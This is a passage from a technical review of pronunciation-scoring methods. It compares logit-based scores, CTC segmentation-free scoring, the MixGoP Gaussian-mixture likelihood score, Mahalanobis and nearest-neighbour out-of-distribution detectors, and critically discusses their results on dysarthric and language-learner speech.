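LogitMargin subtracts one raw logit from another, so it loses the level the logits share, just as softmax does. But it preserves differences between large leads, which probabilities compress. With three phonemes, a lead of 10 logits over both competitors gives a probability of 0.9999, and a lead of 20 gives 0.999999996. The logarithm of either is almost zero, so the difference disappears in an average over an utterance, whereas LogitMargin keeps the full gap of 10.

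A high logit doesn't necessarily mean that a sound is familiar, however. In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the features. Adding the same vector to every phoneme's weights shifts all the logits for a given sound equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so training doesn't directly determine the overall level of the logits. Two classifiers with identical probabilities can therefore rank the same sounds differently by MaxLogit, and only testing a particular classifier can show whether its logit level indicates familiarity.

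### The test on dysarthric speech

In 2023, Yeo and colleagues recast GoP as a problem of uncertainty. They argued that dysarthric speech is out-of-distribution input for a classifier trained on healthy speech, so methods for measuring a network's uncertainty should improve pronunciation scores. Their classifier was a single linear layer on XLS-R's convolutional features, and they judged each score by its rank correlation (tau) with dysarthria severity.

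The speakers with dysarthria all had cerebral palsy. The English recordings came from UASpeech and the Tamil ones from SSNCE, in which 7 speakers had mild dysarthria, 10 moderate and 3 severe. For Korean, 70 dysarthric and 10 healthy speakers each read five sentences twice. Five speech pathologists rated intelligibility, and two pathologists corrected the boundaries.

| Score | English | Korean | Tamil |
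|---|---|---|---|
| GMM-GoP | 0.205 | 0.524 | 0.357 |
| NN-GoP | 0.154 | 0.469 | 0.400 |
| DNN-GoP | 0.184 | 0.424 | 0.468 |
| Entropy | 0.183 | 0.264 | 0.325 |
| Margin | 0.163 | 0.443 | 0.445 |
| MaxLogit | 0.216 | 0.544 | 0.579 |
| LogitMargin | 0.173 | 0.475 | 0.516 |

Every tau was negative, so the table leaves out the minus signs. A negative tau is expected for six of the scores, which should fall as severity rises, but entropy should rise. The researchers probably flipped entropy's sign to match the others, though the paper doesn't mention it. Otherwise, the negative tau would mean that the classifier grew more certain as the speech got worse.

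MaxLogit had the strongest correlation in all three languages. Its improvement over GMM-GoP was large in Tamil (from 0.357 to 0.579) but small in English (from 0.205 to 0.216). The paper gives no confidence intervals, and with so few English speakers, a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Even in Tamil, part of the gain is due to GMM-GoP being a weak baseline, since DNN-GoP reached 0.468. Entropy was the worst score in Korean and Tamil and ranked fourth of seven in English.

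Yeo and colleagues also tried two standard corrections to the logits. Prior normalisation subtracts $\log P(p)$ from each phoneme's logit. This made MaxLogit the best score in the paper, but only by tiny changes, from 0.2164 to 0.2165 in English, 0.5440 to 0.5442 in Korean and 0.5786 to 0.5788 in Tamil. The correction shifts a phoneme's score by the same amount for every speaker, so people who read the same sentence stay in the same order. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive constant, which can't change any ranking by MaxLogit, and tau was identical to four decimals. It weakened the correlation for entropy in every language.

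Neither correction explains the improvement over GMM-GoP, so it must come from dropping softmax. In Tamil, LogitMargin reached 0.516, well above GMM-GoP but below MaxLogit, which suggests that dropping softmax helped both by no longer compressing large leads and by keeping the shared level of the logits. In English and Korean, LogitMargin did worse than GMM-GoP, although it still beat the probability margin.

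Recording conditions might explain some of MaxLogit's gain. Convolutional features stay close to the recorded sound, so the overall level of the logits might partly follow loudness or background noise. If those vary with severity in a dataset, MaxLogit would reflect the recording conditions as well as the speech. Yeo and colleagues didn't test for this. The advantage also disappeared when Choi and colleagues trained classifiers on each corpus's own healthy speakers. With WavLM features, MaxLogit and the log posterior tied on SSNCE, and the log posterior was slightly ahead on UASpeech, at 0.568 against 0.558.

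### The same idea on language learners

In *Evaluating Logit-Based GOP Scores for Mispronunciation Detection*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested logit scores on the speech of people learning English. They used an existing wav2vec 2.0 network, trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC) to recognise the phonemes of many languages, and took the phoneme boundaries from the same network.

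Some of their scores have familiar names but different formulas. Their MaxLogit is the highest logit that the expected phoneme reaches in any frame, instead of the average. That suits the single-frame signals of a CTC network, but it also makes the score sensitive to brief spikes. Their margin is the expected phoneme's logit minus the strongest competitor's, computed in each frame and then averaged. Their DNN score is the negative log of the average posterior, without division by the prior. They also tested the variance of the expected phoneme's logit over the segment, and a weighted mix of the margin and the posterior score.

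One dataset contained 3,130 utterances from 71 Dutch secondary-school students. The other was speechocean762, the dataset of Mandarin-speaking learners, in which experts had marked 3,401 of 91,044 phonemes as mispronounced. The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between a detector's yes-or-no flags and the true labels. It is 1 for perfect flags and 0 for flags unrelated to the labels, and it stays informative when errors are rare.

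| Score | MCC, Dutch students | MCC, speechocean762 | Correlation with raters, speechocean762 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.279 | 0.367 | 0.28 to 0.30 |
| MaxLogit (peak) | 0.286 | 0.350 | 0.44 to 0.46 |
| Margin | 0.342 | 0.174 | 0.17 to 0.19 |
| Variance | 0.184 | 0.308 | 0.34 to 0.36 |
| Margin and posterior mixed | 0.314 | 0.247 | 0.30 to 0.32 |

The margin had the best MCC on the Dutch students (0.342 in the paper's table, 0.347 in its text) but the worst on speechocean762. About 9% of the phonemes it flagged on speechocean762 were real errors, compared with 33% for the posterior score. The posterior score had the best MCC there, but MaxLogit agreed much better with the raters' graded scores. The best score can differ between the two measures because MCC depends on where a single threshold splits the phonemes, while a correlation with ratings also depends on how well the score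 orders the phonemes on either side of that threshold.

The errors in the Dutch data were simulated. The recordings came without pronunciation labels, so Parikh and colleagues left the audio unchanged and edited the expected phonemes, for example by replacing the /ð/ of "this" with /d/. A detector was scored as correct if it flagged a swapped phoneme, whether or not the student had pronounced the word well. If a student had said "dis", the edited label would match the sound, and a detector that accepted it would be scored as wrong.

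Testing with swapped labels probably favours the margin. When a student says a clear /ð/ and the label has been changed to /d/, the strongest competitor is the sound the student produced, so the margin is strongly negative. Real mispronunciations often fall between two phonemes or are poor versions of the right one, and the margin is then less informative.

On speechocean762, MaxLogit marked far too many errors in some vowels, including /ə/ and /u/, and too few in other sounds, such as /æ/, /ʃ/ and /z/, compared with the human raters. Typical logits can differ between phonemes, so a single threshold is likely to be too strict for some and too lax for others. Standardising each phoneme's scores on the reference speakers might help, although Parikh and colleagues did not try it.

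Liao and Chen (2025) got different results on speechocean762 in *A Multi-faceted Statistical Analysis for Logit-based Pronunciation Assessment*. They compared 15 statistics of the classifier's outputs and ranked the margin first and MaxLogit ninth. On half of the data, the margin was eighth and MaxLogit last. The study is hard to rely on because it reports the margin's MCC as 0.370 in the text and 0.118 in the table. The figures in the table also imply that about 10% of phonemes counted as errors, compared with under 4% for Parikh and colleagues. The two groups must therefore have defined a mispronunciation differently, which could be enough to change the ranking of the scores.

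Choosing a classifier score on one population and using it on another is therefore risky. The ranking of scores can reverse completely, so the best score on the first population may be the worst on the second. It is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the speakers, since the Dutch and Mandarin datasets also differ in how their errors arose and how common they were. Without labelled speech from the target speakers, the log posterior or MaxLogit would be a better choice than the margin, because neither came last on either of Parikh and colleagues' datasets. Choosing between those two requires a test on real errors.

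A threshold chosen on one dataset can't safely be reused on another either. Parikh and colleagues picked the threshold that gave the highest MCC on each dataset and reported the MCC at that threshold, so their figures are best cases. According to *A Survey of Automated Presentation Coaching* (2026), systems for language learners set thresholds separately for each first language, using small sets of human-rated speech.

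### Scoring without fixed boundaries

The segmentation-free score from Cao and colleagues, described earlier, is the current form of the classifier approach. It uses softmax probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change it either.

To score the vowel in "cat", where the expected sequence is /k æ t/, the method uses a CTC network, which gives each frame a probability for every phoneme and for a "blank" that stands for no new phoneme. The method adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread /k æ t/ over the frames. It then does the same for every sequence that starts with /k/, ends with /t/ and has any single phoneme or nothing between them. The score is the log of the ratio of the first total to the second.

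If the totals are 0.06 and 0.08, the score is log 0.75, or −0.29, so the vowel was probably fine. If a child says something closer to "kt", the totals might be 0.002 and 0.055, which gives a score of −3.3. The usual CTC training loss is the negative log of such a total, so the score is the difference between two losses. The amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the recording and the number of phonemes.

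Cao and colleagues varied what could fill the gap and measured AUROC on recordings of children. Some errors were real, and they simulated others by swapping the expected phonemes, much as in the Dutch data.

| What may replace the expected phoneme | AUROC, simulated errors | AUROC, real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Another phoneme | 0.989 | 0.891 |
| Another phoneme or nothing | 0.986 | 0.914 |
| Any sequence of phonemes, or nothing | 0.938 | 0.859 |

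The simulated errors were much easier to detect than the real ones, and a different version scored best on them. Children also drop sounds, and a simulation that only swaps phonemes doesn't test whether a version can detect that. The most permissive version did worst on both kinds of error, partly because detecting extra sounds didn't directly raise a version's score.

These results are also some evidence about population shift. The researchers fine-tuned the network on 100 hours of audiobook recordings, and it still reached 0.914 on children without any adaptation. They had no adults on the same task to compare with. They did compare ages on speechocean762, using a model trained on human ratings to combine several segmentation-free features. Its correlation with the raters was 0.635 for children up to 11 and 0.651 for older speakers. The basic score alone had a correlation of 0.450, compared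 with 0.361 for a conventional posterior score.

*Enhancing GOP in CTC-Based Mispronunciation Detection with Phonological Knowledge*, a companion paper by Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025), tested a variant that compares the expected sequence with its single best alternative instead of summing the alternatives. On the Dutch students, the variant raised MCC from 0.242 with forced alignment to 0.595. On the real errors in speechocean762, MCC rose only from 0.365 to 0.395. Agreement with the raters rose from under 0.30 to about 0.50, above the 0.44 to 0.46 that MaxLogit reached with the same network.

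Parikh and colleagues' network has 387 phonetic labels, and trying each one in every position takes time, so they tried allowing only plausible confusions, such as /d/ for /ð/. They estimate that this cuts the calculations for "Would you like wine" from 390 to 40, assuming 39 phonemes and three confusions for each. It also lowered MCC to 0.489 on the Dutch students and to 0.327 on speechocean762, which is worse than forced alignment. A fixed list of confusions contains assumptions about who is speaking and can miss errors its compilers didn't expect. The restriction may not be worthwhile, because *Comparison of End-to-end Speech Assessment Models for the NOCASA 2025 Challenge* (2025) points out that the slow step, running the network, happens only once per utterance and that the comparisons afterwards are fast.

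Many languages have no phoneme recogniser. Wong and Chen (2026), in *Goodness-of-pronunciation without phoneme time alignment*, use general multilingual recognisers that output text and don't assign phonemes to frames. They convert each recogniser's competing transcripts into a network of alternative phonemes and take the posteriors from it. Their features performed about as well as conventional frame-by-frame ones on speechocean762 and a Tamil dataset.

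## Fitting a likelihood model to speech features

Unlike a classifier's probabilities, a likelihood score can show that a sound fits every phoneme badly. Choi and colleagues propose one such score, MixGoP, which fits a mixture of Gaussians to the vectors from a self-supervised speech model.

### How MixGoP works

For the phoneme /t/, the procedure is as follows.

1. Take the centre-frame vector of every /t/ in the reference speech. If there are more than 512, keep a random 512.
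2. Divide the vectors into 32 clusters with k-means, which alternates between assigning each vector to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its vectors.
3. Turn each cluster into a Gaussian with its own mean, covariance and weight, then refine them with expectation-maximisation (EM). EM works out how much of each vector every Gaussian accounts for, re-estimates the Gaussians from those shares, and repeats until the fit stops improving.
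4. When a speaker is meant to say /t/, compute the log density of the /t/ mixture at the new vector.

The other phonemes each get their own mixture in the same way. Fitting needs no atypical speech and no severity ratings. For a vector $z$ and an expected phoneme $p$, the score is

$$\text{MixGoP}_p(z)=\log\sum_{c=1}^{32}\pi_{p,c}\;\mathcal N(z;\,\mu_{p,c},\,\Sigma_{p,c})$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the Gaussian density, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of a component, and the weights $\pi$ sum to one. A lower score means a less typical sound. The formula contains no softmax and no term for how common the phoneme is.

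MixGoP partly returns to older practice. The original GoP also used likelihoods from Gaussian mixtures, as Cao and colleagues recount, but it divided the likelihood of the expected phoneme by that of the best-fitting sequence of phonemes. MixGoP uses only the likelihood of the expected phoneme, without the division.

### Why one Gaussian is not enough

Which allophone of a phoneme a speaker produces, such as the /t/ of "tap" or the /t/ of "butter", depends largely on the neighbouring sounds. If a phoneme has two distinct variants, a single Gaussian fitted to both has its one peak at their overall mean, which may lie between them, at feature values that healthy speakers don't produce.

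Suppose a feature has one dimension and a phoneme has two equally common variants, centred at −2 and +2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. The table gives the log density under a single Gaussian with that mean and variance, and under a mixture with one component per variant.

| Position of the sound | Single Gaussian | Mixture of two |
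|---|---|---|
| −2 (first variant) | −2.11 | −0.92 |
| 0 (between the variants) | −1.64 | −8.23 |
| 2 (second variant) | −2.11 | −0.92 |
| 4 (beyond the second variant) | −3.52 | −8.92 |

The single Gaussian scores the sound at 0 highest, although nobody makes that sound. The mixture's density at 0 is about 1,500 times lower than at either variant. Both models score a sound at 4 lower than the real variants, so a single Gaussian fails badly only when atypical sounds fall between the healthy ones.

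Choi and colleagues argue that phoneme classifiers have the same weakness, because a linear classifier has one weight vector per phoneme, which acts like a single centre. This can be proved for a classifier with one linear layer. A phoneme's logit halfway between two feature vectors is the average of its logits at those vectors. The log posterior is the logit minus a convex function, so its value at the halfway point is at least the average of its values at the two vectors. Such a classifier therefore can't score the point halfway between two variants of a phoneme below both variants, however long it trains, though a classifier with more layers can.

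### Whether the components follow allophones

To see whether the features separate allophones, Choi and colleagues plotted WavLM's last-layer vectors for /ʌ/, the vowel in "cut", from the healthy TORGO speakers. The vectors formed several clusters, and vowels in the same cluster occurred next to similar sounds.

Their measure of phonetic context, mentioned earlier in connection with the choice of layer, extends this to all phonemes. It uses k-means clusters like the ones MixGoP starts from, and its formula is

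$$\frac{\text{MI}(I;E)}{H(E)}$$

Here $I$ is the cluster a vector belongs to and $E$ is its environment, meaning the types of sound before and after it. A consonant's type is its place and manner of articulation, and a vowel's type is its height, backness and rounding. The start or end of a word counts as its own type. $\text{MI}$ is the mutual information between $I$ and $E$, and $H(E)$ is the uncertainty about the environment before the cluster is known. The ratio is 0 if the cluster carries no information about the environment and 1 if it determines the environment. The environment stands in for the variants themselves because TORGO has no transcription of them.

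WavLM and XLS-R scored higher on this measure than two traditional spectral features, mel spectrograms and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). The measure kept rising through WavLM's layers but peaked in the middle layers of XLS-R. Pronunciation scores stopped improving once the measure reached about 0.72.

The pattern is consistent with the idea that allophones matter, but doesn't establish it. Layers also differ in ways other than phonetic context, including how well they separate phonemes, and any of these differences could improve the score. The value 0.72 also depends on the amount of data. If every segment had its own cluster, the ratio would be 1 for any feature. Clusters with few members push the ratio toward 1, and TORGO's healthy speakers supplied only 156 recordings. The comparison between kinds of feature is more reliable, because all of them used the same segments and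 the same number of clusters.

Some clusters could also reflect individual speakers. Choi and colleagues cite a finding that very fine clusterings of speech features capture who is speaking, and TORGO has only seven healthy speakers. A component that describes one healthy person's /t/ would make other healthy people's /t/ look unusual. Counting how many speakers contribute to each cluster would show whether this happens.

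If allophones are the reason for using a mixture, more components should help until there are enough for the main variants. Choi and colleagues tested this with between 4 and 64 components. The table shows the absolute value of Kendall's tau with the human labels.

| Components | UASpeech | TORGO | SSNCE | speechocean762 | L2-ARCTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.704 | 0.544 | 0.545 | 0.175 |
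| 8 | 0.620 | 0.703 | 0.548 | 0.543 | 0.178 |
| 16 | 0.621 | 0.706 | 0.553 | 0.544 | 0.176 |
| 32 | 0.623 | 0.713 | 0.553 | 0.539 | 0.182 |
| 64 | 0.622 | not tested | not tested | 0.537 | 0.179 |

Going from 4 to 32 components raised tau by at most 0.010, and on speechocean762 it lowered tau slightly. With so few speakers, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The test also favours 32 components, because the researchers kept the speech model and layer that had worked best in their main experiment, which used 32. On TORGO, they also compared the mixtures with a single Gaussian. More components did better in most layers, and the differences were larger in the best layers.

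Choi and colleagues point out that the number of components doesn't need to match the number of allophones, because a mixture with enough Gaussians can approximate almost any density. That is true given unlimited data, but with 512 segments per phoneme, raising the number of components from 4 to 32 cuts the average per component from 128 segments to 16. This changes how accurately each covariance can be estimated, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of modelling more variants.

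### From density to distance

The log density of a single Gaussian in $F$ dimensions is

$$\log\mathcal N(z;\mu,\Sigma)=-\frac F2\log 2\pi-\frac12\log|\Sigma|-\frac12\,d^2,\qquad d^2=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Only the last term depends on the new sound, so with one component, ranking sounds by log density is the same as ranking them by $d$, the Mahalanobis distance in that term. This distance measures how far $z$ is from the mean after scaling each direction by how much the data vary in it. If healthy vectors have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, being 1 away from the mean adds 0.25 to $d^2$ in the first direction and 4 in the second.

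A mixture adds up 32 such densities. The sum is at least its largest term and at most 32 times that term, so its logarithm exceeds the largest term's by no more than log 32, or 3.47. This gives a close approximation:

$$\text{MixGoP}_p(z)\approx\max_c\left[\log\pi_{p,c}-\frac12\log|\Sigma_{p,c}|-\frac12\,d_c^2\right]-\frac F2\log 2\pi$$

WavLM-Large and XLS-R-300M produce 1,024-dimensional vectors. For Gaussian data of this dimension, the squared Mahalanobis distance $d^2$ averages 1,024, so an error of 3.47 hardly matters. In practice, the score is the Mahalanobis distance to the best-fitting component, adjusted for that component's weight and spread.

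### Sixteen segments in 1,024 dimensions

The Mahalanobis distance requires the covariance of each component, which 16 segments are too few to estimate. A full covariance matrix in 1,024 dimensions has 524,800 free entries, more than the 524,288 numbers in all 512 vectors for a phoneme, and there are 32 such matrices to estimate.

After subtraction of their mean, 16 vectors vary in at most 15 directions. In the other 1,009, the estimated variance is exactly zero, and the formula would divide by zero. Software prevents this by adding a small constant to every variance. Choi and colleagues used scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and scikit-learn's *GaussianMixture* documents a default of 0.000001. Write $a_i$ for the part of $z-\mu$ along the $i$-th of the 15 fitted directions, $\lambda_i$ for the variance there, and $r$ for the part of $z-\mu$ outside all 15. Then

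$$d^2\approx\sum_{i=1}^{15}\frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i}+1{,}000{,}000\,\|r\|^2$$

Suppose each of the 15 fitted directions has a variance of 1. If a new sound departs by 1 in each of them, this adds 15 to $d^2$, but a departure of only 0.1 outside those directions adds 10,000. The score therefore depends almost entirely on $\|r\|$, the distance from the flat 15-dimensional region that passes through the component's own segments. If a new sound's departure is spread over hundreds of directions, little of it lies in the 15 fitted ones, so $\|r\|$ is close to the plain distance from the cluster's centre.

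Changing the constant to 0.00001 would divide nearly all these distances by ten and barely change the ranking of speakers. But the size of the score has no meaning as a probability. The 0.1 departure produces a difference of 5,000 in log density, which would assign one sound a density e^5,000 times that of another, a ratio that no evidence from 16 segments could justify.

The reference segments also get misleading scores. Each lies inside the region fitted to its own component, so its $\|r\|$ is zero, while a new /t/ from the same healthy person would almost certainly fall outside that region. For this reason alone, an AUROC that compares dysarthric speech with the segments used for fitting could be almost perfect. Evaluation therefore requires held-out recordings, whether or not the speakers are also held out.

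Whether all this applies to MixGoP depends on its covariance type, which the paper doesn't state. The formula has a full matrix for each component, and scikit-learn defaults to full covariance, so MixGoP probably uses that. The library also offers diagonal covariance, which keeps one variance per dimension and ignores correlations. Choi and colleagues have published their code, and anyone who reuses the score should check the setting there. The choice also affects memory, since the full matrices for one phoneme take about 270 megabytes in double precision and the diagonal ones about a quarter of a megabyte.

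With a diagonal covariance, each component has only 1,024 variances, but 16 segments give only a rough estimate of each, with a typical error of over a third of the true variance for Gaussian data. The numerical floor then matters only for dimensions that barely vary or for clusters with a single segment, where every variance is zero. The score becomes the distance from the cluster's centre, with each coordinate divided by its estimated spread. scikit-learn's *Gaussian mixture models* describes mixtures as k-means with information about covariance added. Because that information is poor here, the result with either setting may be close to a scaled distance from k-means centres.

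EM does little to change this. Choi and colleagues observed few or no EM steps and attributed this to the high dimensionality. With full covariances, each segment has a much higher density under its own component than under any other, so EM assigns it completely to that component, gets the same clusters as k-means, and stops. With diagonal covariances, differences between components also add up over 1,024 dimensions, so the assignments are again nearly all-or-nothing. The lack of EM steps therefore doesn't show which type of covariance the researchers used.

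Their test of sample size is more revealing. It varied the maximum number of reference segments per phoneme.

| Maximum segments | UASpeech | TORGO | SSNCE | speechocean762 | L2-ARCTIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.615 | 0.704 | 0.539 | 0.502 | 0.182 |
| 128 | 0.620 | 0.709 | 0.545 | 0.516 | 0.178 |
| 256 | 0.624 | 0.712 | 0.549 | 0.528 | 0.181 |
| 512 | 0.623 | 0.713 | 0.553 | 0.539 | 0.182 |
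| All | 0.620 | 0.713 | 0.548 | 0.536 | 0.197 |

With 64 segments and 32 components, each component has two segments on average. Two vectors vary in only one direction out of 1,024, so a full covariance would contain almost no information about healthy speech. Yet using 64 segments instead of 512 lowered tau by only 0.008 on UASpeech and 0.009 on TORGO. MixGoP's performance must therefore depend mostly on the positions of the centres. With so few segments per component, the centres are also close to the reference segments themselves, so MixGoP resembles a nearest-neighbour score.

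On the dysarthric sets, 64 examples of each phoneme gave most of the performance, which helps anyone with little healthy speech to fit the model on. Even TORGO and SSNCE didn't have enough examples of every phoneme to fit 64 components. This suggests that some phonemes had fewer than 64 segments. If so, their 32 components in the main experiment averaged fewer than two segments each.

To test whether the density model adds anything, one could keep the same clusters, replace the log density with the squared distance to the nearest centre, and compute tau again. Choi and colleagues leave the study of MixGoP's key components to future work. If the density does add something, better covariance estimates might add more. One could reduce the vectors to a few dozen dimensions before fitting, or share one covariance among components. Sharing within a phoneme isn't enough, because 512 segments around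 32 means vary in at most 480 directions. Pooling 40 phonemes of that size would provide up to 19,200 independent deviations from a mean, enough to estimate variance in all 1,024 directions.

### The features matter more than the mixture

MixGoP's results depend far more on the features than on the number of components or segments.

| Dataset | Mel spectrogram | MFCC | XLS-R | WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
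| UASpeech | 0.039 | 0.182 | 0.602 | 0.623 |
| TORGO | 0.196 | 0.282 | 0.713 | 0.707 |
| SSNCE | 0.174 | 0.082 | 0.541 | 0.553 |
| speechocean762 | 0.004 | 0.126 | 0.499 | 0.539 |
| L2-ARCTIC | 0.010 | 0.043 | 0.152 | 0.182 |

Neither a lack of information about severity nor difficulty of modelling explains MixGoP's collapse on traditional features. A classifier trained on the same MFCCs reached 0.428 on UASpeech, against 0.182 for MixGoP, so the features do contain information about severity. They are also no harder to model than WavLM features. MFCCs as Choi and colleagues computed them have 20 dimensions by default, so 16 segments come much closer to determining a covariance than they do with WavLM.

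A classifier can learn to ignore irrelevant differences, whereas a density model treats any unusual difference, including one caused by a voice or a microphone, as a sign of atypical speech. A density model therefore needs features in which distance already corresponds to a difference in pronunciation. Choi and colleagues suggest that self-supervised models have this property and MFCCs don't. The XLS-R and WavLM figures benefit from choosing the best of 25 layers, but that is very unlikely to explain gaps of 0.4.

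### Mahalanobis scores in image research

Most recent research on Mahalanobis scores uses image models. It typically treats photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, as familiar and tests whether a score detects other pictures. The studies below did not test speech, but they examine the same formula with enough data to estimate its parameters properly.

The usual image version differs from MixGoP in two ways. It fits one mean per class and a single covariance shared by all classes, and it uses the distance to the nearest class because the image's class isn't known in advance. It can fail even when the classifier is accurate. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) reports results for SwinV2-B, which has 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet. With the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images, 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in a carefully cleaned test set also passed. For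 another model with 84.5% accuracy, only 31.3% passed.

They traced the problem to the length of the feature vectors. Gaussian vectors in many dimensions have nearly the same length. With 1,024 independent dimensions of variance 1 and a mean of zero, for example, the length is about 32, give or take 0.7. SwinV2-B's vectors also have 1,024 dimensions, but their lengths varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within classes and between them. Longer vectors got larger distances, whether or not the image was familiar. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, so they could be scored as familiar.

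The remedy is to divide every vector by its length before fitting and scoring. For SwinV2-B on the same test set, this reduced the share of unfamiliar images that passed from 58.2% to 31.3%. Across 44 models and five test sets, the average share fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. Three models didn't improve, and in two of these the lengths were already well behaved.

Anyone fitting MixGoP can check the lengths of the healthy vectors for each phoneme in a few lines of code. If the lengths vary widely, normalisation is worth trying, but its effect on speech features is hard to predict because a vector's length might partly reflect loudness or background noise, which a score should ignore, or weak articulation, which it should detect.

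Müller and Hein also note that attempts to add Gaussian mixtures to already trained image models at ImageNet scale have so far failed. The MixGoP results are compatible with this because they show how well it ranks speakers by severity, not how well it detects unfamiliar speech.

Normalisation doesn't remove the dependence on the model. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that detection performance could change substantially with the pretraining data and with fine-tuning, and that a more accurate classifier wasn't necessarily better for detection. They split the distance into separate directions, each weighted by one divided by its variance. The number of directions needed to reach nearly the best performance ranged from a few to most of them, depending on the model. In one model, the directions with the least variance gave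 the best detection.

In that model, the low-variance directions were informative because ImageNet has over a million training images, enough to measure small variances. In a MixGoP component with a full covariance, 1,009 directions have the lowest possible variance, and therefore the largest weight, only because 16 segments are too few to measure how healthy speech varies in them.

Janiak and colleagues also propose an adjustable normalisation, which divides a vector by its length raised to a power β. A β of 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and a β of 1 gives every vector the same length. They choose β from the familiar data, using a measure that combines how many directions the data vary in locally with how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. Choosing β this way usually did better than fixing it at 0 or 1. The best value varied greatly between models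 and datasets, so a value chosen for images wouldn't suit speech. But the procedure for choosing β might work for speech, and it needs no atypical speech, which speech developers often lack.

Another variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the familiar data. Janiak and colleagues found that it helped most in models that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned on ImageNet, which are the closest match to WavLM and XLS-R as MixGoP uses them. In Müller and Hein's comparison, however, the relative distance was only slightly better on average without normalisation (41.8% against 42.5%) and worse with it (38.9% against 34.9%).

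In a direction where all phonemes have the same mean, the two Gaussians have the same centre and variance, so their contributions cancel in the subtraction. The relative distance therefore ignores changes unrelated to the differences between phonemes. A hum that shifts every vector the same way might not affect the score, which would help with recordings like those in UASpeech. A hoarse or breathy voice might not affect the score either, though it could be a symptom that matters to a clinician.

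How a model was trained also affects which family of scores works best. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that the ranking of detectors correlated (r from 0.37 to 0.70) with measures of neural collapse, the tendency of a classifier's vectors to shrink towards one point per class as training goes on. Scores based on class centres or decision boundaries did better in models with more collapse.

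*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) bases part of its score on collapse. In a collapsed model, a familiar image is close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, so its distances to the classes vary a lot. An unfamiliar image's distances vary less because no single class stands out as much. *MahaVar* adds this variance to the normalised Mahalanobis distance and reports better detection on three image benchmarks. The pattern was weaker in a model with 768 dimensions and 1,000 classes, because 1,000 means need at least 999 dimensions to be equally far apart.

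English has about 40 phonemes, so 1,024 dimensions would leave room for that arrangement. But WavLM and XLS-R learn without phoneme labels, so nothing in their training pushes the features for each phoneme to shrink to a point. The separate clusters for /ʌ/ in different surroundings are evidence that the features don't shrink this way. Also, /s/ is naturally closer to /ʃ/ than to a vowel.

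## Nearest-neighbour and support-vector detectors compared with likelihood

MixGoP's score is roughly the distance to the nearest of 32 centres, so simpler methods might rank speakers just as well. Choi and colleagues compared it with k-nearest neighbours (kNN), one-class support-vector machines (SVMs) and four classifier scores on the same features.

### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Choi and colleagues follow the version of kNN that Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) developed in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. The method stores the feature vectors of the reference data. For a new input, it computes the Euclidean distance to every stored vector and returns the k-th smallest distance, where a larger value indicates a less familiar input.

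Suppose again that a phoneme has two variants, one around −2 and one around +2. The reference speech contains eight segments, at −2.4, −2.1, −1.9, −1.6, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1 and 2.4. The table gives the distances to the second and fifth nearest segments.

| Position of the sound | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (first variant) | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| 0 (between the variants) | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 (beyond the second variant) | 1.9 | 5.6 |

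With k = 2, the real variant gets by far the lowest score. With k = 5, the sound at −2 has only four neighbours in its own group, so the fifth comes from the other group. This makes it score as stranger than a sound at 0, which no healthy speaker makes. A very small k is sensitive to alignment errors. If the aligner misplaces one reference segment and it lands at 0, a new sound at 0 gets a distance of 0 with k = 1, but still 1.6 with k = 2.

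Choi and colleagues searched each phoneme's reference segments separately, set k to 10% of them, and used the largest distance among the k nearest. Any variant that makes up less than 10% of a phoneme's reference segments therefore has the problem in the last column of the table. MixGoP can represent rarer variants because each of its 32 components holds about 3% of the segments. Part of any advantage MixGoP has over kNN could therefore come from the 10% rule.

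Sun and colleagues searched the whole training set for neighbours, not one class at a time, and chose k by validation for each dataset. They used 50 for a dataset with 5,000 images per class, 200 for one with 500 per class, and 1,000 for ImageNet, which has about 1,000 per class. Because k ranged from 1% to about 100% of the class size, these choices don't provide a fixed percentage to copy.

kNN is closer to a likelihood score than it looks. If the k-th of $n$ reference vectors is at distance $r$, a ball of radius $r$ around the new sound $z$ contains a share $k/n$ of the reference data. Dividing that share by the volume of the ball gives an estimate of the density,

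$$\hat p(z)=\frac{k}{n\,V\,r^{F}}$$

where $F$ is the number of dimensions and $V$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1. A larger $r$ always means a lower density, so within one phoneme the distance and the estimated density rank sounds in the same order.

Sun and colleagues use a version of this estimate to prove that a threshold on the distance is equivalent to a threshold on the estimated probability that an input is familiar. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely anywhere outside the dense region of familiar data. Dysarthric speech isn't spread evenly, because a weak /t/ still resembles a /t/. The proof explains why kNN behaves like a density, but it doesn't guarantee that kNN will detect dysarthria well.

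Two methods that rank single sounds identically can still rank utterances differently, because each averages its scores over the utterance. Suppose one utterance has two phonemes at distances 1 and 9, and another has two at distance 4. The first has the larger mean distance (5 against 4), but the second has the larger mean log distance (1.39 against 1.10). MixGoP's log density falls roughly with the square of the distance, and the mean squares are 41 for the first utterance and 16 for the second. A few very odd phonemes therefore affect MixGoP's average more than kNN's.

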